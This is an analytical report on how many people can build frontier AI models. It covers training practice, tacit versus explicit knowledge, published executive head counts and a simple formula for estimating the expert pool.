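# How many people hold the know-how needed to build frontier AI models

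## What building a frontier model involves and what it means to hold the know-how

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given date. The best-known ones come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They write text and computer code, answer questions in most fields of study, and carry out long tasks with software tools. To build one, a developer needs data, computing power (compute) and people who can turn the two into a working model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of acquiring these for a leading system at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The people are the hardest part to measure. Executives, investors and former laboratory staff have offered figures from a few dozen to about a thousand, and whether any of these is right depends on what it counts.

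Know-how here means everything people must know to build a model, whether or not anyone has written it down. It doesn't include the chips, the raw data or the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a finished model). A thief who copies the weights can run the model without knowing how to build another.

Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how companies develop the most advanced models. The fullest accounts therefore come from developers of open models, which usually trail the frontier somewhat. One of the most detailed is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes a family of six models and releases their data, code and training logs. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, the numbers set during training.

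### From plan to finished model

A full training run costs too much to repeat, so a team makes most of its decisions beforehand, on small models. It chooses the model's size and usually adapts an architecture (internal design) that already works. Then it trains small versions, changes one thing at a time and keeps the changes that help. The K2 Team used such tests to set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The best rate was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large needs about half the rate.

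The test results were less clear for other choices. The team had planned to feed its largest model about 67 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per step, close to the figure that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had published for its V3 model. On three small models, the team compared a scaled-down version of this batch with one half its size. The smaller batch lowered the final training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by 3 to 5 per cent. On validation text, which the models had not trained on, the smaller batch lowered the loss by about 1 per cent at one model size and 0.4 per cent at another, but raised it slightly at the third. The team decided that these mixed results, from models a small fraction of the size, were good enough to justify halving the batch.

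This preparation takes a lot of computing time. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) lists the computing time used for SmolLM3, a small open model that the company trained. Its engineers ran more than 100 tests, and tests and debugging together took 161,280 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), compared with 276,480 for the main run.

Alongside the tests, people collect text, clean it, remove duplicates and decide in what proportions to mix web pages, code, mathematics and other material. Intuition is a poor guide to these choices. Adding scientific papers, for example, can make a small model worse, according to Hugging Face, because academic prose is so specialised and narrow in style. The K2 Team settled on about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. It compared mixtures by predicting how each would score at full scale, instead of relying on scores from small tests, and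 so chose one heavy in ordinary web text. It changed the mixture again partway through training the largest model.

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Bengio and colleagues write that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for the most advanced models. Engineers decide how to divide the model and the data among the chips, and keep the training running when hardware fails or the error suddenly jumps.

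On the largest K2 model, the standard response to a jump in the loss was to restart from the latest saved copy, or checkpoint, at most 250 steps back. The team went back further forty times. Near step 199,555, for example, the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18. Restarts from step 199,500 repeatedly failed at almost the same place, until the team rolled back to step 196,000 and the run got past it. About a thousand steps later, the problem returned. More than forty restarts from one checkpoint failed, and the run continued only after a rollback to step 200,000. The team had deliberately given its monitoring software no rule for such cases, so when a run fails repeatedly at one step, an engineer examines it and decides how far to rewind.

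After pretraining, the K2 Team trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, which also lengthened the passages it could handle from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000. Post-training then shaped the model's skills and behaviour. This stage usually needs less compute than pretraining but a great deal of labour. Developers show the model worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and reward good results when it attempts tasks (reinforcement learning).

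Teams must also decide how to arrange these steps. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of eight steps used at Amazon, each starting from the result of the one before. Broadly, the Amazon team put rewards that a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics, near the beginning. They put the reward most open to gaming, another model's opinion of an open-ended answer, last, so that the model being trained had less time to learn to exploit it. The K2 Team instead trained five specialist models separately, for search, tool use and other domains, and merged them into one. Both teams produced competitive open models. *Rufus-Air* states that some of its conclusions come from training experience and not from full experiments.

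Evaluation happens throughout the process. People choose the tests, judge whether a change in score is real, and decide what to fix and when to stop. When the K2 Team tested its merged model, it found that the model had trouble with unfamiliar formats in the software that connects it to tools, so it added a last round of fine-tuning to address this. Hugging Face advises teams to check first that their evaluation software reproduces the published scores of other models, because every later decision will depend on it.

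### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Some of what these teams know, such as the learning-rate rule, can be written down in a document. The engineer's sense of how far to rewind a failing run is much harder to write down. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) distinguished explicit from tacit knowledge in a chapter on nuclear weapons design written with Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and pass on by impersonal means such as papers and computer files. Tacit knowledge has not been put fully into words, and perhaps cannot be, so documents alone will not transfer it.

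The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who said that we can know more than we can tell. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Most adults can do it but hardly any could explain how, and children learn by being shown and then practising. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge spreads more slowly than explicit knowledge, because it passes from person to person, and that it can die out if nobody practises it.

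Their definition covers both knowledge that nobody has written down and knowledge that would be hard to write down. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, gives an example of the first kind from Iran, where engineers lost a number of uranium centrifuges before they discovered that the technicians assembling them had to wear fabric gloves. One sentence in a manual would have prevented the losses. Model building also involves plenty of this unwritten knowledge. Tunstall wrote in a lecture announcement, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that mattered never make it into the final paper.

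Fuller records would fix that part of the problem. The K2 Team has published detailed records, with logs of 58 training runs and 380 saved checkpoints, so a reader can follow exactly what its engineers did near step 199,555. But that reader might still not know what to do when a different run fails in a different way. Hugging Face's engineers doubt that reading is enough. They call training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expect a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year.

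Know-how can be tacit without being secret. Thousands of engineers may share the tacit skill of debugging a large computing job, while a company elsewhere keeps an explicit fact secret, such as the proportions of its data mixture.

### Four meanings of holding the know-how

"Knowing how to build" a frontier model can mean at least four things. K2-Horizon's contributor list is detailed enough to show how much the number of people who qualify depends on the meaning used, although K2-Horizon is not a frontier model.

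Holding the know-how can mean having access to the code, the settings, the data recipe and the results of failed tests. The K2-Horizon team put its recipe on the internet, so there is no useful limit on the number of people with access to it. At a company that keeps its methods private, the count is everyone who can read the relevant files, which may include people who couldn't use them.

Counting the people who have mastered one component gives a different figure. The K2-Horizon list names 77 core contributors across ten kinds of work, 13 of whom worked on pretraining methods and software. An expert on filtering web text need not know how to distribute a model across a cluster, and vice versa. All 77 know something necessary, or at least useful, but it would be odd to say that each could build the model.

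To lead a whole training run, a person needs to understand every part well enough to trade one off against another, and have the judgement to act when the run goes wrong. The K2-Horizon list has two names under "Concept, Design, and Leadership", one of which also appears under five other headings. The list records roles, not abilities, so more than two people may well have been able to lead the run, though the number is still likely to be far below 77. If people learn this skill mainly by practising it, the number who have it also depends on how many large runs take place, and each frontier run uses an enormous amount of money and hardware.

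Another kind of know-how is the ability to invent techniques that will make future models better or cheaper. Contributor lists cannot identify the people who have it, because the evidence appears only after they make an advance. These people may also work outside the team that builds the model. K2-Horizon, for example, uses the transformer architecture, which other researchers published in 2017, and its two largest sparse models follow a design from DeepSeek. Someone who invents such a method may be unable to run a large cluster, and a team that only wants to match an existing model does not need an inventor. The number of inventors is therefore a poor guide to how many groups could reproduce existing models.

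### Holders, teams and dates

A team can also hold know-how that none of its members holds alone. The contributor list of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) credits one person with the pretraining data mixture and four others with running the training job and debugging it in emergencies.

For this reason, the number of people who hold some of the know-how, the size of the smallest team that could build a given model (the minimum team), and the number of such teams that could work at the same time are three separate quantities. Suppose building a model takes at least eight people: one who can lead the run, four specialists in training systems and three in data. Suppose also that the world has 6 such leaders, 40 systems specialists and 30 data specialists, with no overlap. At most six teams could work at the same time, because each needs a leader, even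 though dividing the 76 people by eight gives enough for nine teams.

More generally, if *H* people have a skill and each team needs *m* of them, there can be at most *H*/*m* teams, rounded down. The skill with the lowest result sets the ceiling. In the example, thirty more data specialists would not add a team, but one more leader would. The real number is lower than the ceiling because employers, borders and unwillingness keep some people from working together.

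Hugging Face's engineers guess that as few as two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, if they had enough compute. Post-training and adding abilities such as handling images would take a few more people. The guess isn't based on an experiment, but the engineers have trained several models themselves.

The estimate is also for an old model. A few years earlier, dozens of contributors had worked for a year to build BLOOM, an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the BLOOM group also had to create its own training software and text collection. Later teams can use tools and data that earlier ones had to make, which is partly why the number of people able to build any given model tends to grow.

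The know-how needed to build a frontier model changes as the frontier advances. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in a discussion excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, a web page of notes on that model, that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on the same stack of software and hardware as GPT-4. An engineer who left after GPT-4 would have had the know-how for that model but only part of what its successor required. The number of people who can build a frontier model therefore depends on the model and the date. The number who could have built GPT-4 in 2023, the number who could build it now and the number who could build today's best model may differ greatly.

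The number of people with this know-how affects who else can build frontier models. If the world's experts could form only a handful of teams, a government or company with plenty of chips might still fail, and a few people changing jobs could decide whether the capability spreads. If they could form hundreds, chips and money are the main barriers, and controls on hardware will limit the spread more than efforts to guard staff. Secrecy depends on the kind of knowledge as well as on how many people hold it. A competitor can acquire tacit skills by hiring a small group of people who have them, while an explicit secret can leak in a single file. How long a leading developer stays ahead depends largely on how quickly rivals can hire or train the people they need, or work out the same methods themselves.

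## What the know-how consists of

The know-how behind a frontier model ranges from ideas that fit in a sentence to habits of working together that a team takes years to form. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines how to protect the new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It defines five levels of security, and the properties it bases its analysis on can also be used to sort insights by how easily they spread.

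Four of these properties affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size, the number of people who need access to it, the medium it exists in, and whether outsiders can observe it. Two more affect its value to a rival: how well it transfers to other models and machines, and how long it stays useful. In the report's example, a tuning trick that someone could explain in a few sentences differs on almost every property from a custom training pipeline, the chain of software that turns data into a model, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

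| Property | An idea that fits in a sentence | A pipeline of tens of thousands of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One person can remember it | A thief has to copy files |
| Access | Sometimes a few researchers, until it enters the shared code | Many engineers work on parts of it; few know the whole |
| Medium | Memory, chat messages, slides, a few lines of code | Code and configuration files, plus the memories of the people who maintain them |
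| Observability | Low if it affects only training; high if users can see the result | Low, though a model's speed and price give hints |
| Transferability | Often good, under the right conditions | Often poor, because the code suits one cluster and one model design |
| Shelf life | Until rivals find it or something better | Parts expire with each new generation of hardware |

Some of the most valuable insights are small, so size does not reliably protect them. Experts at a RAND workshop said that an idea as compact as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a training recipe is valuable only to a group with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out.

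### Short ideas and long pipelines

The recent history of the optimizer Muon shows how much engineering a short idea can require. An optimizer is the algorithm that decides how each training step changes the parameters. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used Muon to train its Kimi K2 model, which has about a trillion parameters. Under Muon, the raw scores that determine how strongly one token influences another can grow until training becomes unstable. The model computes these scores in parallel units called attention heads. Moonshot's simple remedy, QK-Clip, checks each head after every update and, if any of its scores has exceeded a set threshold, shrinks the weights that produce them.

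Other developers could adopt this without meeting anyone from Moonshot, and *Motif 3* (2026) did so. But to use Muon at its scale, *Motif 3* also had to solve three engineering problems: how to divide Muon's calculations among many chips without repeating work, how to monitor the attention scores with little computation, and how to fit the optimizer's stored data into memory.

*Dion3* (2026) traces Moonshot's success with the Muon optimizer to several favourable conditions. Older versions of two common training frameworks happened to store data in a way that suited Muon, though later versions dropped it. In Kimi K2's design, most of the matrices that Muon had to process were small. Moonshot also split the model among chips in a way that spread the work with little communication. A team that knew only the idea would probably have discovered these conditions by running into problems, but once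 someone has listed them, other teams can read about them.

A pipeline is written down because a computer has to run it, but the reasons for its design are not always recorded in the code, so a newcomer with every file may not know which parts are safe to change. Published papers supply only some of the missing information, as Tunstall observed. Nous Research's *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* lists debugging sessions and "2 AM fixes" among what papers usually leave out.

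### Settings and data

A method's settings can be harder to reuse than the method itself. Moonshot set the threshold for QK-Clip, its method for limiting attention scores, at 100. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) examines QK-Clip in the fine-tuning of a much smaller model of about 7 billion parameters. That model's highest attention score was already about 4,800 before fine-tuning and changed by no more than 1 per cent afterwards, so there was no growth to control. A threshold of 100 would have shrunk about 27 heads whose scores are normally large. With the paper's own optimizer, clipping made the results worse.

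Settings also change with model size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives them for two models of similar design, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. For the larger model, the developers lowered the peak learning rate from 0.00027 to 0.0002 and raised the maximum batch from 75.5 million tokens to 94.4 million. That cut the learning rate by about a quarter, whereas the K2 Team's square-root rule would have cut it by more than half. Both teams may have chosen well, since their models and batch sizes differ, but neither could safely have used the other's choice without testing it.

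Post-training results may carry over from small models to large ones more easily. Nathan Lambert worked on Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from the research institute Ai2. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, he writes that these results now transfer extremely well, although bigger models may need less data and usually need a lower learning rate. Engineers can learn in advance which direction to adjust, but how much they need to adjust can be surprising. *Llama 4*, a web page of notes, quotes Meta as saying it had to discard 95 per cent of its fine-tuning data for its largest model, compared with 50 per cent for smaller ones.

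Data mixtures are easy to write down, so they are also easy to keep secret by leaving them out. DeepSeek published its exact learning rates but described its more than 32 trillion tokens of training text only by broad category, such as mathematics, code and web pages, although a table of proportions would take up less space than the optimizer settings.

Cleaning the data takes more than a list of rules, because software that works on a sample may fail on the whole collection. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), an outside account by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Meta switched from public web data to text from its own web crawler partway through training Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. It reports that the team then struggled to clean the new data and remove duplicates because nobody had tested the process at that scale.

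### Faults that appear only at scale

Small tests can miss rare faults that occur often in large runs. If a bug has a chance *p* of affecting any one chip during a step, the chance that it affects at least one of *n* chips is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly *np* when *np* is small. Suppose *p* is one in ten million. A test on 100 chips would hit the bug about once in 100,000 steps, so its engineers might never see it. A run on 100,000 chips would hit it about once in 100 steps.

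Larger models can also become unstable during training in ways that their developers do not fully understand. While training the V4 models, DeepSeek's engineers met repeated jumps in the loss, and rolling back to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. They linked the jumps to extreme values in the model's mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. One remedy they found limits the size of certain values inside the experts. The other chooses the experts using slightly older parameters than those used for the rest of the calculation, and the software switches it on only after a jump. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, both remedies work, but why they work remains an open question. Because DeepSeek could publish the remedies in full but could not explain them, another team cannot be sure when they will fail.

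Teams can also write down part of the diagnosis. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model, describes software that compares the current loss with a running median and flags any jump above a set limit. The team let training continue through a narrow spike but rolled back after a cluster of wide ones. Such rules reliably detect trouble but do not find its cause.

Reports of faults at other developers are less certain. In May 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Notes on pretraining parallelisms*, which relays what an unnamed person told him about failed runs. According to one account, a rounding error initially disrupted the training of GPT-4. Training software combines the work of many chips by adding up their gradients, the corrections that each chip calculates from its share of the data. OpenAI reportedly did this in a 16-bit number format, in which the gaps between representable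 numbers widen as the numbers grow. From 2,048 upwards the format can represent only even whole numbers, so adding 1 to a total of 2,048 leaves it unchanged. (The notes put this limit at 1,024.) Adding ten thousand ones in turn would therefore give about a fifth of the right answer. A small test could miss the error because a short sum never reaches the limit.

Another story concerns routing in Llama 4. When each token goes to the experts that suit it best, some experts get too much work and others too little. Meta instead let each expert take the tokens that suited it best, which balances the load. But then the treatment of one token can depend on later tokens, which don't exist yet when the finished model is writing. The notes report a rumour that this explains Llama 4's disappointing performance. Patel and colleagues give a partly different explanation. They believe that Meta changed the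 routing method partway through training and ended up with a worse model than if it had used the standard method throughout. Neither account is first-hand, but they agree on the faulty component, and the mechanism is plausible.

Dwarkesh Patel asked whether training runs fail in a handful of ways that a laboratory could fix permanently. The person he spoke to expected new faults to keep emerging at each scale. If that is right, part of the know-how for the next model does not exist until somebody tries to train it.

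### How OpenAI trained GPT-4.5

The best public account of such work at a leading company concerns GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) calls it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet". In April 2025, several of the people who built it discussed the project in a recorded conversation. According to the excerpts in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, they had started about two years earlier, knowing that a large new cluster was coming, and worked for about a year before the training run began. The project took hundreds of people and, one speaker said, almost all of OpenAI's effort.

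The team spent much of that year reducing risk. It did several very large trial runs and studied whether each proposed feature would still help as the model grew. Six to nine months before the launch, the machine-learning and systems groups began designing the model and the computing system together, since each limited what the other could do. No single cluster had enough chips for the tenfold jump OpenAI wanted, so the engineers had to make several clusters work together on one run.

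They started the run with many problems unresolved, which the speakers described as normal. Waiting for a perfect system would have left expensive chips idle. Failures were frequent at first because the hardware was new, and became rarer as the engineers got to know it. At one point the status tracker showed completion about two years away. The estimate fell as the team fixed faults and improved the system during the run.

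In the project's best-known episode, the team saw several kinds of error that seemed unrelated. It also saw crashes, perhaps one in every hundred or thousand steps, which a speaker quoted in *GPT 4.5* said would have been very easy to dismiss. OpenAI had built tools to distinguish hardware faults from corrupted data and mistakes in its own code, but the engineers still disagreed about the cause and voted on the competing theories.

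The theory with the fewest votes was correct. The bug was in torch.sum, a function that adds numbers in PyTorch, a free software library that much of the field uses. OpenAI ran most operations with other code and fell back on PyTorch only in minor cases. While reading through the code, an engineer noticed that one of these cases followed a code path that most users never reach. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025) explains that certain uncommon patterns of data then caused the program to access memory illegally. When the engineers fixed the bug, all the seemingly separate faults disappeared.

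Anyone can now state the finding in a sentence, and the faulty code was already public. The team found the fault because its members investigated a rare crash and kept looking after the more likely explanations had failed, a habit that is much harder to copy than the correction.

Watching the run also took judgement. Staff followed the loss curves and other signals, which were so noisy that one speaker compared the task to reading tea leaves. About half the time, something that looked very bad turned out to be fine, and the speaker thought a lower share of false alarms would have meant they weren't looking closely enough. A written threshold could not easily replace this judgement, because the team had chosen to be suspicious and then had to decide each time whether to act on the suspicion.

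Even the test used to judge experiments could mislead. Patel and colleagues report that OpenAI tested its experiments on its private code, which it assumed the model had never seen. During the run, staff realised that parts of that code came from public sources, so the model had memorised them and looked better than it was. In the recorded conversation, however, an OpenAI speaker called the same code a very good test because it was not publicly available. OpenAI may have removed the copied parts, but neither account mentions this.

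Some of this experience went into better software. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI could use the new system to retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people.

### What failed and what to try next

A team that has tried many methods knows which ones to avoid. For example, Meta's Behemoth model used a form of attention that reduced computation by dividing text into fixed blocks. The first token in each block had no direct access to the text before it, and Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou believe this damaged the model's ability to reason over long passages. They think Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem in time. A rival can learn to avoid this design from a one-sentence explanation and save months of work.

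Most failures never become public. The Tülu 3 team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, hundreds of them from its own experimental training runs, to develop one recipe. Records of the discarded versions would help others, but a failed test is hard to interpret because the idea may have been sound and the code wrong. Someone who ran the test is more likely to know how far to trust the result.

Choosing the next experiment is even harder to put into rules. Lambert's main principle is to use the smallest model that gives a reliable signal. Tülu 3 followed it: about 80 per cent of its experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and about 19 per cent used 70 billion, with only a handful at 405 billion. But a team still has to judge which signals are reliable. Sometimes a team skips most of the small tests and gambles on a large run, which researchers call a "yolo run" (from "you only live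 once"). Interconnects describes managing these runs well as a coveted skill.

### Knowledge that belongs to the team

Lambert bases his account on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier companies and on his own projects. He finds that the core language-modelling teams at successful companies stay small even as the companies grow. Team members share results quickly, ideally in one room, and the people training the models pass information to the managers who set priorities. Companies can add people to collect data or write evaluations fairly easily. But Lambert thinks it is practically impossible to enlarge the group that makes the final decisions on architecture and data, because every improvement has to fit with all the others.

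Many of the failures he describes involve capable people. Managers impose technical choices that experiments do not support, teams include somebody's work so that the person can claim a contribution, or groups produce good research but cannot combine it into one model. Meta's experience is consistent with this. It had money, chips and skilled researchers, but Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou say that research directions competed and nobody in charge decided between them. As a result, some design choices went into Behemoth without proper small-scale tests. A year later, *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) still described the company's infrastructure organisation as bloated, with middle managers spending resources on over-engineered technology.

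This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has compared otherwise similar teams under different management, and people tend to see good habits in organisations that have already succeeded. Lambert also calls compute the largest determining factor of success. Still, Behemoth's troubles are hard to explain by a shortage of chips or individual talent. Lambert's advice is short and available to any manager, but a company that follows it must still find technical leaders whose decisions others trust.

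### From a conversation to months of shared work

An engineer could explain QK-Clip, a learning rate, a known dead end or the cause of the torch.sum bug in one conversation, and could send a data mixture in a short message. A pipeline has to be transferred as files, and the recipients then need time to adapt it to their own machines. Diagnosing a new fault, deciding which experiment to trust and combining many people's work into one model all take practice, and a team has to learn the last of these by working together.

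The Tülu 3 post-training recipe took about four months to develop, even though the team had already produced two earlier recipes and had little basic know-how to catch up on. Lambert estimates that a team working continuously on the same problem would have needed about a month less. He thinks two to four focused engineers could now apply the published approach, but that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. Post-training teams can improve their models almost continuously, while pretraining teams get only a few large runs a year to learn from.

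## Published head counts and how to estimate the number

In May 2025, eight people gave Reuters estimates of how many researchers belong to the elite behind large language models. The estimates ranged from a few dozen to around a thousand, according to the Gulf Times reprint of the article. Figures from named executives vary even more. Most were quick answers in interviews, and some later articles loosened or dropped the definitions that came with them.

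### Where the figures come from

Two of the best-known figures come from Naveen Rao, who ran generative AI at the software company Databricks. In March 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that there might be only a couple of hundred qualified people. The passage, which Slashdot and OODA Loop excerpted, is about people who have trained large language models from scratch or can help solve hard problems such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The count may therefore include people who have never trained a model, since someone can reduce hallucinations in a finished one.

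Sloan (2024), in *‘Craziest talent war I’ve ever seen’*, soon defined the same group more vaguely, as people with high-level qualifications and experience in training language models and troubleshooting new AI platforms. The Blaze's opinion essay *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?* later repeated Rao's figure without its date, as if it still held.

In December 2024, a journalist asked Rao whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model. Rao's only answer on the number was "Yeah" (The Verge, *The AI talent wars are just getting started*, 2024). That is consistent with Rao's other figure of a couple of hundred, so the two statements are not evidence that the pool grew during 2024.

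David Luan, who then led Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, gave a more detailed answer in August 2025. In a podcast interview, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, the host asked how many people could conceive and build a whole frontier model. Luan said he would trust probably fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget for the job. He said another 500 or so would be extremely valuable contributors to a project that already had enough of the 150. The host remarked that the total was still under 1,000, and Luan agreed. Both executives were interviewed for The Verge, and both times the interviewer supplied the round number, so their agreement on "under 1,000" is weaker support than it looks.

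In the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, but that probably only dozens needed the implementation details of a given breakthrough at a given company. The second figure is small because it covers one breakthrough at one company. If five companies each had ten breakthroughs, and 30 people needed the details of each one, the need-to-know lists would have 1,500 entries in total. The number of people would be lower because many would be on several lists.

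The smallest recent figure comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who said on the podcast *No Priors* in June 2026 that "a dozen or a couple dozen people" could make real progress in AI. The conversation was about Biohub, the non-profit biology organisation he founded with Priscilla Chan, but Çıtak (2026) and others reported the remark as a statement about AI breakthroughs in general. In the same episode, which *Biohub* (2026) transcribes in part, Zuckerberg said that biology models are smaller than language models because there is less data to train them on. A team of two dozen might be enough for a biology model but far too small for a frontier language model.

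Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that about 150 AI researchers with enough funding could probably create an OpenAI (Burleigh, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he’s created more billionaires in his team*). He added that OpenAI and DeepMind, which is now part of Google, had each been about that size.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given by far the highest figures. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reported his estimate that many thousands of people could make key discoveries in superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. In the full quotation, which Fortune (2025) published, he said he thought OpenAI could find many thousands of such people and that there were probably tens or even hundreds of thousands in the world.

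Journalists have also published estimates. In early 2024, Efrati wrote in *The Talent Battle Behind Musk's Feud With OpenAI* that the experts in building cutting-edge, large-scale models would barely fit on the bleachers of a high school gym. In July 2025, Fortune put the number of people able to push the boundaries of large language models at about 2,000, citing only "estimates". In May 2026, Mealha gave the most recent worldwide figure in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, writing without a source that perhaps a few hundred people could build frontier systems at scale.

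| Speaker and date | Figure | Who the figure counts | Interest at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao, March 2024 | A couple of hundred | People who have trained a large language model from scratch or can help solve problems such as hallucinations | Worked for a company competing for such people |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Thousands | People at the leading companies with access to the most important secrets | Was arguing for much tighter security |
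| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Dozens | People who need the details of one breakthrough at one company | As above |
| Rao, December 2024 | Under 1,000 (interviewer's figure) | Researchers who can build a new frontier model | Was recruiting while Databricks raised $10 billion |
| Fortune, July 2025 | About 2,000 | People able to push the boundaries of large language models | Unknown, as the estimates are anonymous |
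| Huang, July 2025 | About 150 | Researchers needed to create a company like OpenAI | Sells chips to AI developers |
| Altman, August 2025 | Many thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands | People capable of making discoveries in superintelligence | Was losing staff to Meta |
| Luan, August 2025 | Under 150 | People Luan would trust with a very large amount of compute | Was building a research team at Amazon |
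| Luan, August 2025 | Under 1,000 (interviewer's figure) | The group above plus about 500 valuable contributors | As above |
| Mealha, May 2026 | A few hundred | People able to build frontier systems at scale | Journalist with no evident stake |
| Zuckerberg, June 2026 | A dozen or two | A strong team able to make progress in AI | Was speaking for Biohub, which competes for AI researchers |

### Different questions, and speakers with something at stake

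Most of these figures could be true at the same time because they count different groups. Huang and Zuckerberg estimated how many people one team needs. Aschenbrenner counted people who could see the secrets and people who needed to. Altman counted people able to make discoveries, most of whom have presumably never worked on a frontier model. Only the estimates by Rao, Luan and Mealha and the anonymous ones in Fortune are attempts to count the people in the world who can already do the work, and they apply different tests. Of the four meanings of holding the know-how, Luan's 150 come closest to people who can lead a whole training run, and the other 500 to people who have mastered a component.

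Luan's test also depends on which engineers Luan knows. An American executive may never have met the engineers who lead training runs in China, and so would struggle to judge whether to trust them with a billion dollars' worth of chips.

Luan's 150 are people fit to take charge, whereas Huang's 150 are a company's whole research staff, so the two figures don't imply that the world has only enough experts for one OpenAI. Luan thought a project should surround its junior staff with "a couple of folks" who had learned the lessons of earlier training runs. He also compared model training to a sports team, which needs ten of the best players rather than a hundred average ones. If each team needed ten of the 150, there could be up to 15 teams, with about 33 of the other 500 contributors on each. Even one of the strictest published counts therefore allows for more teams than there are companies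 at the frontier today.

None of the speakers explained how they arrived at a number, and several were recruiting or raising money. Databricks was finishing a $10 billion funding round in the week of Rao's December interview. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said the company would spend the proceeds on competing for AI talent, according to Fortune (2024). Rao said the money would largely let employees sell their shares, which is one way to keep them. Luan argued that the price of experienced researchers was "totally rational" because there were so few of them. Luan had come to Amazon in a deal that brought over most of the technical team of Adept, a startup Luan had co-founded. Investors and employers who believe in the shortage will pay more for such a team.

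Altman had the opposite incentive. Meta was offering OpenAI's researchers enormous sums, which gave him good reason to say that thousands of other people could do the work.

These interests do not make the figures wrong. People who recruit researchers for a living know the candidates better than almost anyone else. But they mostly know the people they would like to hire, so their estimates are likely to miss engineers in other countries and people who are not yet well known.

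### An estimate from its parts

A rough estimate can be built from two parts that other people can check and change. The first is the core team at each developer, meaning the people who work directly on designing and running the training of its main models. The second is people who have left these developers and whose knowledge is still current, excluding anyone who has joined another developer in the group, since they are already counted in that developer's core team.

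Let *D* be the number of developers and *c* the average size of a core team. Each year a share *q* of core staff leaves, and a share *s* of those leavers goes outside the group. Their knowledge keeps a fraction *r* of its value from one year to the next. If the core teams stay the same size, *Dcqs* people go outside the group every year. The latest year's leavers count in full, those of the year before count for *r*, those of the year before that for *r*², and so on. The series 1 + *r* + *r*² + … adds up to 1/(1 − *r*), so the total is

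*N* = *Dc* × [1 + *qs*/(1 − *r*)].

Suppose ten developers have 100 core staff each, 15 per cent of them leave every year, a third of the leavers go outside the group, and knowledge loses half its value each year. The core teams contain 1,000 people, and 50 of the 150 who leave each year go outside the group. If this year's 50 count in full, last year's 50 count as 25, the 50 from the year before count as 12.5, and so on, the leavers add 100, for a total of about 1,100.

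CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* reports that Luan left Amazon after less than two years. Under the rule, if he joined another developer in the group, he would count as part of that company's core team. Otherwise he would count as one person in the first year, half a person in the second and a quarter in the third. The 100 in the example therefore measures knowledge, and the actual number of former staff is larger. If their knowledge faded smoothly rather than in yearly steps, the leavers would add about 72 instead of 100, which hardly changes the total.

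The example is an illustration, since all five inputs are assumptions. Its main use is to show which of them matter.

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 1,100 |
| Knowledge takes two years to lose half its value | About 1,170 |
| All leavers go outside the group | 1,300 |
| Half of the core staff leave each year | About 1,330 |
| Three developers instead of ten | 330 |
| 30 core staff at each developer | 330 |
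| 500 core staff at each developer | 5,500 |

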